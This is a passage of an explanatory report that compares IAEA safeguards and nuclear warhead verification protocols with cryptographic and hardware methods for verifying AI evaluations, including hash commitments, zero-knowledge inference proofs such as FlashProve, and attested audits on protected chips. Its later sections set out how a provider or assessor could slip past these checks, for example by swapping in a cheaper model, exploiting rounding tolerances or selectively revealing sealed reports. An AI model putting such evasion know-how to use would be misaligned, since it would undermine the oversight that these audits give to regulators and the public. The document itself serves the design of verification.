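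Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium releases invisible particles that are very hard to clean away, and a laboratory can analyze a single one. The agency labels the cloths with code numbers so the analysts do not know which country they are testing. It sends the cloths to laboratories in several countries so one laboratory can check another. This is similar to the backchecks that Gujarat's regulator never started.

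The standard safeguards agreement forbids the IAEA from sharing what it learns with anyone except its board and the staff who need it. The agency can publish summaries only if the board decides to and the countries concerned agree. As with AI, these limits are meant to protect trade secrets and prevent misuse, since the plans of an enrichment plant would help anyone who wanted to build a secret one.

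Readers know more about Iran than about most countries because the board requires regular written reports on it. The agency marks these reports for official use only, but reporters often see them within hours. The board released the June 4, 2026, report after six days.

### Why accounting cannot find one bomb's worth

Inspectors check a plant's plutonium accounts by adding the amount that arrived during the year to the amount there at the start, then subtracting what left and what remains at the end. If nothing is missing and every measurement is perfect, the result is zero.

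The measurements are imprecise in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates the plutonium. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With a measurement error of 1%, the annual balance at a plant that size would have a standard error of 80 kg. The agency counts 8 kg as enough for one weapon, so the error would be ten times the quantity it wants to detect.

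If the agency accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg (1.645 times the measurement error's standard deviation of 80 kg). A country that stole 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for a country that stole nothing. Accounting alone would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if the country took about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 weapons.

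Checking the material balance every month helps a little. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, so the standard error falls to 6.7 kg, and the alarm would detect a theft of 8 kg in one month about a third of the time. But twelve tests a year would produce a false alarm in almost half of all years, because each test adds another chance of one. A theft of 0.7 kg a month would still be almost undetectable.

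Nuclear material accounts sometimes have large gaps. In 2003 Japan disclosed that 206 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at its Tokai plant after 25 years, about 3% of the total handled there. Japan later attributed most of the shortfall to plutonium in waste and to radioactive decay, and the IAEA saw no sign of theft.

The agency therefore monitors the plant itself as well as its accounts. Inspectors compare the pipes and walls with the plans during construction, before radiation makes parts of the plant inaccessible. Instruments track the liquid in the tanks, and cameras and radiation detectors cover the ways out. Inspectors may work at the largest plants around the clock. A thief would have to get the plutonium past all of this, and a container in the wrong corridor is much easier to notice than a 0.1% shortfall in the accounts. These measures probably raise the chance of detection a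 great deal, but nobody can calculate that chance as precisely as the chance that the accounts would reveal a loss, so the agency's confidence in such a plant depends partly on judgment.

### Correct and complete declarations

All these checks start from the country's own declaration. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if the country has left nothing out. Inspectors can confirm everything in a declaration and still miss a secret enrichment plant that the country left out.

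The agency words its annual conclusions accordingly. The table groups the 190 countries that the IAEA covered for 2024.

| Conclusion | Countries |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 92 |
| The specific material or facilities under safeguards remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as agreed | 8 (the five nuclear powers in the NPT, plus India, Israel and Pakistan) |
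| No conclusion | 15 |

The agency calls the verdict in the first row the "broader conclusion" because it also covers undeclared material. Iran must have been among the 92 countries in the second row, since it fits none of the other groups. By then the agency had spent years asking Iran to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The verdict applied only to Iran's declared material, so it was consistent with suspicion about undeclared material, but a reader who overlooked the word "declared" could have mistaken it for an all-clear.

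To draw the broader conclusion, the agency must also find no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country. It studies satellite images, trade data and scientific papers, and visits places that handle no nuclear material. Nobody can prove that a hidden plant does not exist, so the conclusion's reliability depends on how thorough the search was. The work can take many years. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), 75 countries received the broader conclusion for 2025 and the agency was still evaluating another 63.

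The agency also withholds conclusions when it lacks evidence, which is a good reason to take the ones it issues seriously. The 15 countries without a conclusion had little or no nuclear material but used an old form of agreement that the agency considers too weak to support one. The European Union noted that Ukraine did not get the broader conclusion for 2025 because conditions beyond its control kept inspectors from some of its material. The agency withheld that conclusion even though it had found no sign of a weapons effort. An assessor mainly concerned with pleasing its members might have issued it anyway.

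### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors and fuel stores at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. Iraqi scientists were also working on uranium enrichment at Tuwaitha, in undeclared buildings that the inspectors did not enter.

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors almost unlimited access. Within months they uncovered a weapons program that employed thousands of people. Iraq was enriching uranium partly with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the 1940s. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September, inspectors found papers on weapon design and refused to give them back, so Iraqi forces held the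 inspectors in a Baghdad parking lot for four days.

The earlier inspections had tested whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had done little to test whether it was complete. The declared material was also less secure than it seemed. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel. It hoped to build a bomb before inspectors could react, but the war stopped the program.

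In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for enrichment equipment, certain research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. The country may cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check. The protocol is voluntary, and by the end of 2024 it was in force in 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA.

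The agency did much better in Iraq the second time. In March 2003, after about three months of renewed inspections, its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. He also reported that documents describing Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were forgeries. The United States invaded later that month, and its own investigators found no revived program either. The agency had wide access on the ground and reached a more accurate conclusion than the American government, which had far more money for intelligence.

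### What samples showed in North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its first declaration, the country said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at its reprocessing plant in Yongbyon, and laboratories dated the plutonium they collected.

The method works because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has become americium after one year, 9% after two and 13% after three. The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but they would all have given the same age if North Korea had told the truth. The plutonium also did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same operation.

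The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The agency wanted to examine two sites that seemed to hold reprocessing waste, and American satellite images suggested that North Korea had tried to disguise one of them. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, a rarely used right to visit places outside a country's declaration. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

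On April 1 the board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium program in 1994, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency never found out how much plutonium the country had separated before 1992. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return "if and when requested" as a goal.

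### What the agency can no longer verify in Iran

On June 12, 2025, the board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites since then. The United States and Israel began attacking those sites again in February 2026.

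The most worrying missing material is uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the bombing began. That amount contains about 265 kg of the isotope uranium-235, and the agency considers 25 kg of the isotope in highly enriched uranium enough for one weapon. The agency aims to detect the loss of one weapon's worth within a month (IAEA, 2025), but by late 2026 inspectors had not checked the stockpile for seventeen months.

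The IAEA states explicitly what it does not know. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) says the agency "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency also could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium or how many enrichment centrifuges it had. It did not accuse Iran of diverting the missing stockpile, and its wording allows for the uranium being either buried under rubble or hidden elsewhere. In financial auditing terms, this is closer to a disclaimer than to an adverse opinion.

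The agency does have some clues. The IAEA reported that satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the enriched uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American think tank, complained that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had given the media much more detail about the uranium's location than the June report contained. The complaint is fair, because readers cannot easily tell whether Grossi was describing firm evidence that the agency kept out of its report or giving his own best guess.

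Inspectors had never seen one of the missing facilities, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, along with a rule that requires a country to declare a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.

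Iran told the agency in November that monitoring could not resume while the American president was threatening further attacks. The AP article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) also reports that Iran asked the agency to protect its information after the United States offered up to $20 million for details of Iran's nuclear program. The concern is reasonable, because information that helps inspectors find uranium could also help an attacker find it. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western powers, including the United States, replied that there was no technical obstacle to inspection and accused Iran of "stonewalling". The agency says Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances, but acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation.

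The IAEA board voted 23 to 3 on September 9, 2026, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) describes this as the first such step in 20 years. The council imposed sanctions after the 2006 report, but Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judges that it is unlikely to act this time, because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto anything the council proposes.

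### Powers that AI assessors lack

A country that keeps the IAEA out of a declared plant breaks a treaty obligation, whereas Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information without breaking any law. The agency's statute requires its board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, which has the power to punish it, but in practice a majority of the board can decide when to report. The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and took fifteen months to report it.

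Inspectors come from dozens of countries, and governments fund the agency according to a fixed scale, so a country cannot choose a lenient inspector or threaten to stop hiring one. But a country can reject individual inspectors, much as OpenAI can refuse members of Transluce's team. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists.

The agency's members can also partly check its work with their own satellites and spies, and they often disagree with one another. A government that thinks the agency has missed something can bring its evidence to Vienna, as the United States did with its images of North Korea. No comparable group of outsiders can look inside Anthropic or OpenAI to check an assessor's verdict.

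Neither treaties nor contracts can bind an unwilling party forever. But a country that leaves the NPT must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council and explain its reasons, whereas companies could leave METR's pilot silently.

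## Confirming a nuclear warhead without revealing its design

IAEA inspectors can weigh the plutonium at a civilian plant and measure its radiation, as long as they keep the results confidential. A country will not let foreign inspectors see such measurements of its nuclear warheads, because they would reveal the weapons' design. A country that agreed to destroy warheads would therefore have to convince inspectors that a sealed container held a real warhead, without letting them learn anything else about it.

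Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly avoided the problem by checking missiles and bombers, which inspectors can see. These checks leave out warheads in storage. They also can't prove that a country has destroyed any warheads, since it could dismantle fakes and keep the real ones. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes two ways to make a fake. An isotopic hoax has the right shape but is made of cheaper material, such as reactor-grade plutonium. A geometric hoax uses the real material in a shape that wouldn't work, such as rough slabs instead of precisely made spherical shells.

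### Machines that show only pass or fail

An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and displays only a permitted answer, such as a green light for pass or a red light for fail. The inspector fears that the owner has rigged the machine to show green for a fake, while the owner fears that it will leak the measurements, perhaps through a hidden memory chip, so each side needs to check it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, call the owner's check certification and the inspector's check authentication.

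Anything that reassures the inspectors tends to alarm the warhead's owner, and vice versa. Inspectors would like to take the measuring machine home afterward and examine it, but the owner will not release a device that has just measured a warhead, so the owner usually supplies the machine and keeps it. A paper in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) explains how an owner could exploit this. A modified chip might pass every test and malfunction only at a certain temperature, and some modifications are too subtle for inspectors to find. Inspectors could pick one of ten circuits at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart, but they still could not examine the one that was used.

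Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on information barriers from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. It aimed to put surplus weapons plutonium under permanent IAEA monitoring, so that neither country could use it in weapons again. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, wrote in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that every measurement method the partners considered could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. The partners settled on a barrier that would check three attributes: whether a container held plutonium, whether it held at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as weapons plutonium does, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed minimum.

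Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the partners chose not to confirm that the objects were warheads or parts of warheads, so a plain lump of weapons plutonium would have passed. The test was good enough for taking plutonium out of military use, but not for counting destroyed warheads. Glaser and colleagues point out that checking attributes also lets the owner know exactly which cheats will pass. If the minimum were 2 kg of plutonium and a warhead held 4 kg, the owner could remove almost half and still get a green light.

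In 2002 the project's working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent inspections. That conclusion was optimistic, because Shea had called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task a year earlier. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from a Vienna research center, still lists authentication as unresolved. The Bush and Putin administrations ended the project and declared it a success, but neither country ever negotiated an agreement to use its results.

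Britain and Norway began working on the problem in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain could not legally share weapon secrets with it. They designed an information barrier together, and each built one from ordinary commercial parts that inspectors could swap and examine. After a measurement, inspectors could recheck every module except the one that had processed the data, which is the part a cheating owner would most want to rig.

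The two countries swapped roles for an exercise in June 2009. Norway played a nuclear power called Torland, and British inspectors from "Luvania" followed a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt through several days of dismantling. They marked their seals with glitter set in glue, because nobody can reproduce the random pattern. The barrier correctly showed a green light in all four uses. But the inspectors did not practice checking Torland's equipment for tampering, so the result showed only that the barrier worked when its owner was honest.

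*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes several problems with the inspections. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. Inspectors sometimes outnumbered their hosts, so some could have taken measurements unsupervised. The inspectors were highly confident that the object had gone through the whole process, but they could not confirm that it had been the declared weapon to begin with. The two countries call this the initialization problem.

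In a second exercise in December 2010, Norwegians inspected a British site whose hosts had instructions to put security first. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were built. The inspectors left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantling process and unable to judge whether the hosts could fool the radiation detector, and a better detector would not have helped much.

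Norway and the United Kingdom tested their barrier on real plutonium in 2012 and 2014. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), they still called it a research tool. They also warned that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in those people for confidence in the process. The same warning applies to AI assessors who spend months working beside a company's staff.

### A proof with marbles

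A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Computer scientists developed these proofs in the 1980s for mathematical statements, but the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management paper explains the idea with marbles.

Alice has two cups that hold the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. Suppose it is 37. She privately puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles and finds 100 in each. He could have predicted that total if Alice was honest, so he learns nothing about the 37 from it.

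Suppose Alice is lying, and the cups hold 37 and 45. She could put 63 marbles in one bucket and 55 in the other, but she has to do this before Bob chooses. If he pairs them the way she hopes, he finds 100 in both buckets. If he pairs them the other way, he finds 92 and 108. Bob therefore catches her half the time. If they play five rounds, with new buckets each time, her chance of escaping is 1 in 32.

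### Counting neutrons instead of marbles

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a version for warheads in *Nature* in 2014. A machine fires neutrons at an object, and detectors behind the object record how many get through at each point. The counts form a picture of the object's inside, like an X-ray, and the inspector must never see that picture.

The detectors are tubes of gel filled with tiny droplets. A droplet expands into a visible bubble when a neutron sets it off. The tubes contain no electronics that anyone could rig. The bubbles last, so the owner can preload a detector with bubbles before the inspection, like the marbles in Alice's buckets.

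Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out the procedure. With one reference warhead, which the inspector already accepts as genuine, and one other item to check, it goes like this:

1. The two sides agree on a total bubble count for every detector and on how far a result may stray from it. The total is the count a detector would show if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
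2. In private, the owner measures how many neutrons a genuine warhead lets through to each detector, from several angles. For each angle, the owner prepares two sets of detectors and preloads every detector with the number of bubbles needed to make up the total.
3. The inspector names an angle, then chooses at random which set of detectors goes with which item.
4. The machine fires the agreed number of neutrons at each item, and both sides check the dose with their own instruments.
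5. Both sides count the bubbles. If the items match, every detector shows the agreed total, apart from random noise.
6. The inspector picks some of the detectors, clears their bubbles with pressure, and tests that they really respond to neutrons.

Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, used a total of 5,000 bubbles per detector in some of their simulations. Suppose a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 3,000 bubbles at one detector. The owner preloads that detector with 2,000, so a genuine item brings the count to 5,000. A substitute that lets through more neutrons, making 3,400 bubbles, brings the count to 5,400.

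Neutron counts vary at random, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected count. For an expected count of 5,000, that is about 71, so the substitute's count is more than five standard deviations too high. A genuine item would produce a count that high at a given detector less than once in ten million measurements.

An inspector could also learn the secret from the noise in the counts. If the owner put in exactly 2,000 bubbles every time, only the other 3,000 would vary, and an inspector who saw a standard deviation of about 55 instead of 71 could work out the 3,000. The owner therefore preloads the detectors with neutrons too, so that the preload varies with a standard deviation of about 45. Together, the two sources of noise give a standard deviation of 71 (the square root of 45² + 55²), the same as if no warhead had been there.

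Small substitutions are harder to detect. One that adds 3,100 bubbles brings the total to 5,100, which is only 1.4 standard deviations too high, a gap that often occurs by chance. Quadrupling the agreed total would double the gap to 2.8 standard deviations, but the measurement would take longer. In simulations in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management paper, a total of 1,000 was enough to detect large replacements of tungsten by lead in a test object. To have a 95% chance of detecting a replacement of only 7% of the tungsten, the inspectors might need a total of 32,000.

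### Why the inspector chooses last

An owner whose fake adds 3,400 bubbles could preload 1,600 to reach 5,000. But the reference warhead needs a preload of 2,000, and the owner cannot know which set the inspector will use with which item.

| Inspector's choice | Count for the reference warhead | Count for the fake |
|---|---|---|
| The pairing the owner wants | 3,000 + 2,000 = 5,000 | 3,400 + 1,600 = 5,000 |
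| The opposite pairing | 3,000 + 1,600 = 4,600 | 3,400 + 2,000 = 5,400 |

As with the marbles, the fake passes one round half the time and all five rounds about 3% of the time. The owner could instead preload 1,800 in each set, but then the counts would be 4,800 and 5,200 however the inspector paired them. Both are 2.8 standard deviations from the expected count, and repeated tests would soon expose the pattern.

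Inspectors can also check many items at once. Suppose there are ten items, including the reference. If five are fakes, a random assignment has a 1 in 252 chance of giving every item the preload meant for it. A cheating owner does better by faking all nine of the others, because the assignment then works whenever the reference gets its own preload, a 1 in 10 chance. If a mismatched item also has a 10% chance of passing by luck, Philippe and colleagues calculate that the owner escapes detection at most 19% of the time. A second round would cut that to under 4%.

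Cheating also puts the owner's secrets at risk, because when the preload and the item do not match, the pattern left in the detectors can reveal part of the design.

### Laboratory tests

Philippe and colleagues tested the method at Princeton on two-inch cubes of aluminum and steel, hidden under a black hood. They measured from a single angle, using seven detectors and about 1,200 bubbles in total. An arrangement that matched the reference gave the expected flat result. Three fakes stood out: one had the cubes swapped from left to right, one had an extra steel cube and one was missing a steel cube. The fourth fake, which had an aluminum cube in place of a steel one, was marginal, because a genuine match would give a result at least that unusual about once in 77 tests.

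Vavrek and colleagues at MIT object that fast neutrons pass through some materials in much the same way, so a well-chosen substitute could fool the Princeton method. Neutrons of other energies may help detect such a substitute. In Glaser and Goldston's simulations, slower neutrons could distinguish weapons-grade plutonium from a less pure grade.

The MIT group used a different measurement that identifies isotopes directly. They sent a beam of high-energy photons through a mock warhead and then onto a metal foil. The mock warhead was depleted uranium encased in plastic, which stood in for the explosives. Each isotope absorbs photons at its own energies. In a real inspection, only the owner would know what was in the foil, so the inspector could not tell how much of the signal came from the warhead. The method distinguished the uranium from a thicker lead fake with almost the same mass per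 square centimeter.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) used slow neutrons and a metal filter whose composition the owner would keep secret. Its reference object was a cylinder of molybdenum and tungsten, which stood in for two isotopes of plutonium. Measurements of about five minutes detected fakes with the wrong proportions of the two metals. A box with the same layers matched the cylinder when measured from the front but not when turned by 45 degrees, so an inspector should choose the angle at random.

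The greater sensitivity comes with drawbacks. Vavrek and colleagues concede that their method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees scrambled measurements instead of a yes or no. The method of Engel and Danagoulian works only on a warhead's plutonium core, since the explosives around it could weaken the beam about a thousandfold. The owner would first have to take the weapon apart while inspectors made sure that nobody swapped the core.

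None of these experiments used plutonium or a real warhead, which university laboratories could not obtain. The experiments are good evidence that the physics works, but weaker evidence that inspectors could use the methods inside a weapons plant.

### What a match leaves open

A match proves that two objects are alike, but both could be fakes. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes a review of the protocol by experts at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, who pointed out that all the items could match because the containers were all empty. Somebody has to establish by other means that the reference warhead is genuine.

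The usual proposal is for inspectors to arrive at a missile base unannounced and pick a warhead at random from a missile that is ready to launch. A country has good reason not to arm its missiles with fakes, though it might plant a few to fool inspectors. Marleau and colleagues suggest picking several warheads and comparing them. If half the missiles carried identical fakes, five warheads picked at random would all be fake only about 3% of the time, and any mix of real and fake warheads would show a mismatch. To fool inspectors reliably, the country would have to disarm most of its missiles.

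Inspectors would then have to guard the reference, perhaps for years, because they would use it at every later inspection. They would depend on seals, cameras and escorts, and any lapse would cast doubt on every verdict that followed. An AI company that wanted to prove which model it had tested would also need a trustworthy reference copy.

Honest mistakes can leak secrets too. A slightly misplaced detector could leave the outline of a part in the counts. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show the bare preload, which is a complete negative image of the warhead. The Sandia experts thought inspectors would want to see the equipment reject a fake, which would also reveal part of the preload. One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before counting, since a single wrong count shows a mismatch wherever it came from.

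Glaser and Goldston suggest that the inspector photograph the detectors without developing the film. The owner checks the detectors in private for leftover secrets before releasing them, and the inspector then compares them with the photographs. This stops the owner from altering a bad result, but the owner could still refuse to release it. The option to refuse would be much like a company's right to redact a finding, except that the inspector would always know when the owner had used it.

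A zero-knowledge proof also convinces only the people who take part in it. The record of a successful inspection is a list of numbers close to 5,000, which anyone could have made up. The inspector knows that the detectors were chosen at random and so needs to trust the owner less, but the public still has to trust the inspector as much as before. Cryptographers often want a proof to convince only its participants, but Marleau and colleagues note that this is a drawback in arms control, where both countries want to convince others that they are not colluding.

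The method also cannot find undeclared warheads, a problem Glaser and Goldston call very important but leave aside. A country could pass every test while keeping a hundred warheads in a secret bunker, much as Iraq hid its enrichment program from inspectors checking its declared fuel. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents prototype software for tracking warheads and verifying treaty compliance without revealing a country's sensitive records. Such software might expose contradictory records, but it would not detect a warhead missing from all of them.

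## Cryptographic and hardware proofs for AI evaluations

The warhead protocol convinces only the inspectors who take part in it. For some claims, AI companies can give evidence that anyone can check later, because a model is a file and running it is a calculation. Anthropic, for example, could in principle have proved the benchmark scores it gave METR for its unreleased models without showing anyone the models. It could not have proved in the same way that its staff answered METR's questions frankly, or that METR drew the right conclusion.

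### Sealing a report with a hash

A commitment is a short published code that fixes a document's content without revealing it. The code is computed with a hash function, a public formula that accepts a file of any size. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a code of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

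METR could have sealed the full text of its November report like this:

1. METR finishes the report and adds a long random number to the end.
2. It hashes the file and publishes the code in a dated public log that nobody can edit.
3. It publishes the redacted report and keeps the full text and the random number.
4. If Anthropic later agrees to release the text, METR publishes both.
5. Anyone can hash them and see whether the code matches.

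The random number prevents guessing. If METR hashed only the sentence "The speed-up is 1.97", a rival who guessed the wording could try each of the 201 figures from 1.00 to 3.00 until one produced the published code.

METR could also hash each paragraph separately, together with its own random number, and then hash the list of resulting codes. If Anthropic released a single paragraph, readers could confirm that it came from the original while the rest stayed secret. A parliamentary committee that received the full text in confidence could check that it was the text METR had written.

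A matching code doesn't show that the text is true. If METR misread a chart in October, the sealed report would contain the misreading and the code would still match. An assessor could also seal a harsh report and a lenient one, then reveal whichever looked better, so readers need a log of every commitment the assessor made. A commitment can't force anyone to reveal the text, although readers can see that the text is still sealed.

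Companies can also seal their own material. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests a rule requiring developers to commit every checkpoint, and the software they build around their models, to at least one independent body. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar design, in which devices on the network record what a company's AI hardware is doing. The company keeps the records and gives the verifier only signed hashes. If the verifier later asks to see a record, the company cannot alter it without the verifier noticing.

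### Proving what a model did

A hash can identify a model but doesn't show how the model behaves. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to prove a model's test score. The company publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what the model does. It runs the model on each test question and produces a zero-knowledge proof that weights with this hash give that answer to that question. Anyone can then check the proofs and add up the score without seeing the weights.

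These proofs take their random choices from a hash of the company's own earlier messages, and in practice the company cannot control the result. Unlike a warhead inspection, they therefore need nobody present to make the choices, and a stranger can check them years later.

South and colleagues demonstrated the method on image classifiers and on small language models in the style of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They also addressed a problem for secret tests, which is that a competitor can train a copy of the model on its published answers. A company may therefore prefer to prove only the final score, which requires another proof that it added up the hidden answers correctly.

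The obstacle was computing time. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described proofs for language models as thousands of times slower than running the model, and infeasible for large models.

### What FlashProve proves

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a provider can use such a system to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a large model whose weights Meta has published. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main figures.

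| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the model | 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Preparation | 39 minutes once per model, enough for about 16 million requests |
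| Computing power | About 72 times that of running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

A 72-fold overhead is still far too high to prove every reply, but a company doesn't need to. South and colleagues suggest answering first and proving a reply only if a customer or auditor challenges it. If a company had to prove one reply in 1,000, its computing bill would rise by about 7%. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of its replies, its chance of escaping detection after 50 random challenges would be about 0.5% (0.9^50). The company must not be able to predict which replies will be challenged.

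FlashProve's proof covers less than the headline figures suggest. According to Solberg (2026), whose paper *Sable* presents a rival system, FlashProve by default checks only a single token, the model's top prediction for what follows a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that makes a chatbot's answers vary. If a company cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply.

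Checking one token is enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter. For 1,000 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each, the proofs would take about 2.6 hours on one chip. Checking one token is not enough for the tests METR and Apollo care about most, where a model works for hours as an agent and writes far more than 1,024 tokens. Solberg's system has proved sequences of 16,384 tokens, but on models of about 30 billion parameters.

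Another limitation is that FlashProve proves the behavior of a modified version of the model, which may differ from the one customers use. Companies run their models with rounded decimal numbers, and Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues note that running the same model twice often gives different results because of tiny numerical differences. A proof needs an exact calculation, so FlashProve's version uses whole numbers. According to Solberg, its most likely next token differs from the ordinary model's in 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, only about a quarter of 20-token replies would match throughout. A company could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to its customers.

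In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove what the ordinary model did by checking a random sample of its calculations and allowing for rounding. The default settings are so tolerant that a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without being caught. Song chose these settings to catch companies that switch to a cheaper model, which would change nearly all of the calculation. They suit a customer better than a safety assessor, because changing a few words can turn a dangerous answer into a harmless one.

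Solberg's proofs cover whole replies, including the sampling, but they aren't zero-knowledge. An outsider could work out the model's weights from about 20,000 proofs, which rules out regular public use with secret models.

Someone also has to check the proof system itself. The FlashProve team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all match. A person still has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express the intended claims.

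### Private tests on protected chips

A proof of computation keeps the model secret from the assessor, but the company still sees the test questions because it has to run them, and it can then train its next model on them. If both the model and the test must stay secret, the two sides need a place to combine them that neither can look into.

Some chips can run a program in encrypted memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. They also provide hardware attestation, a message signed by the chip that identifies the program it is running. Apollo's company attestations depend on the honesty of OpenAI's managers, while a hardware attestation depends on the chip and its manufacturer.

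Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used such chips for a test in which neither side trusts the other:

1. The chip starts the testing program in protected memory. It signs a message that contains the program's fingerprint and a new encryption key.
2. The company and the assessor check the signature and make sure the fingerprint belongs to the program they agreed on.
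3. The company encrypts its model and the assessor encrypts its test, so that only the protected program can read them.
4. The program runs the test and releases one overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the result, and a public log stores it.

Customers can later use the same method to confirm that their replies come from the tested model.

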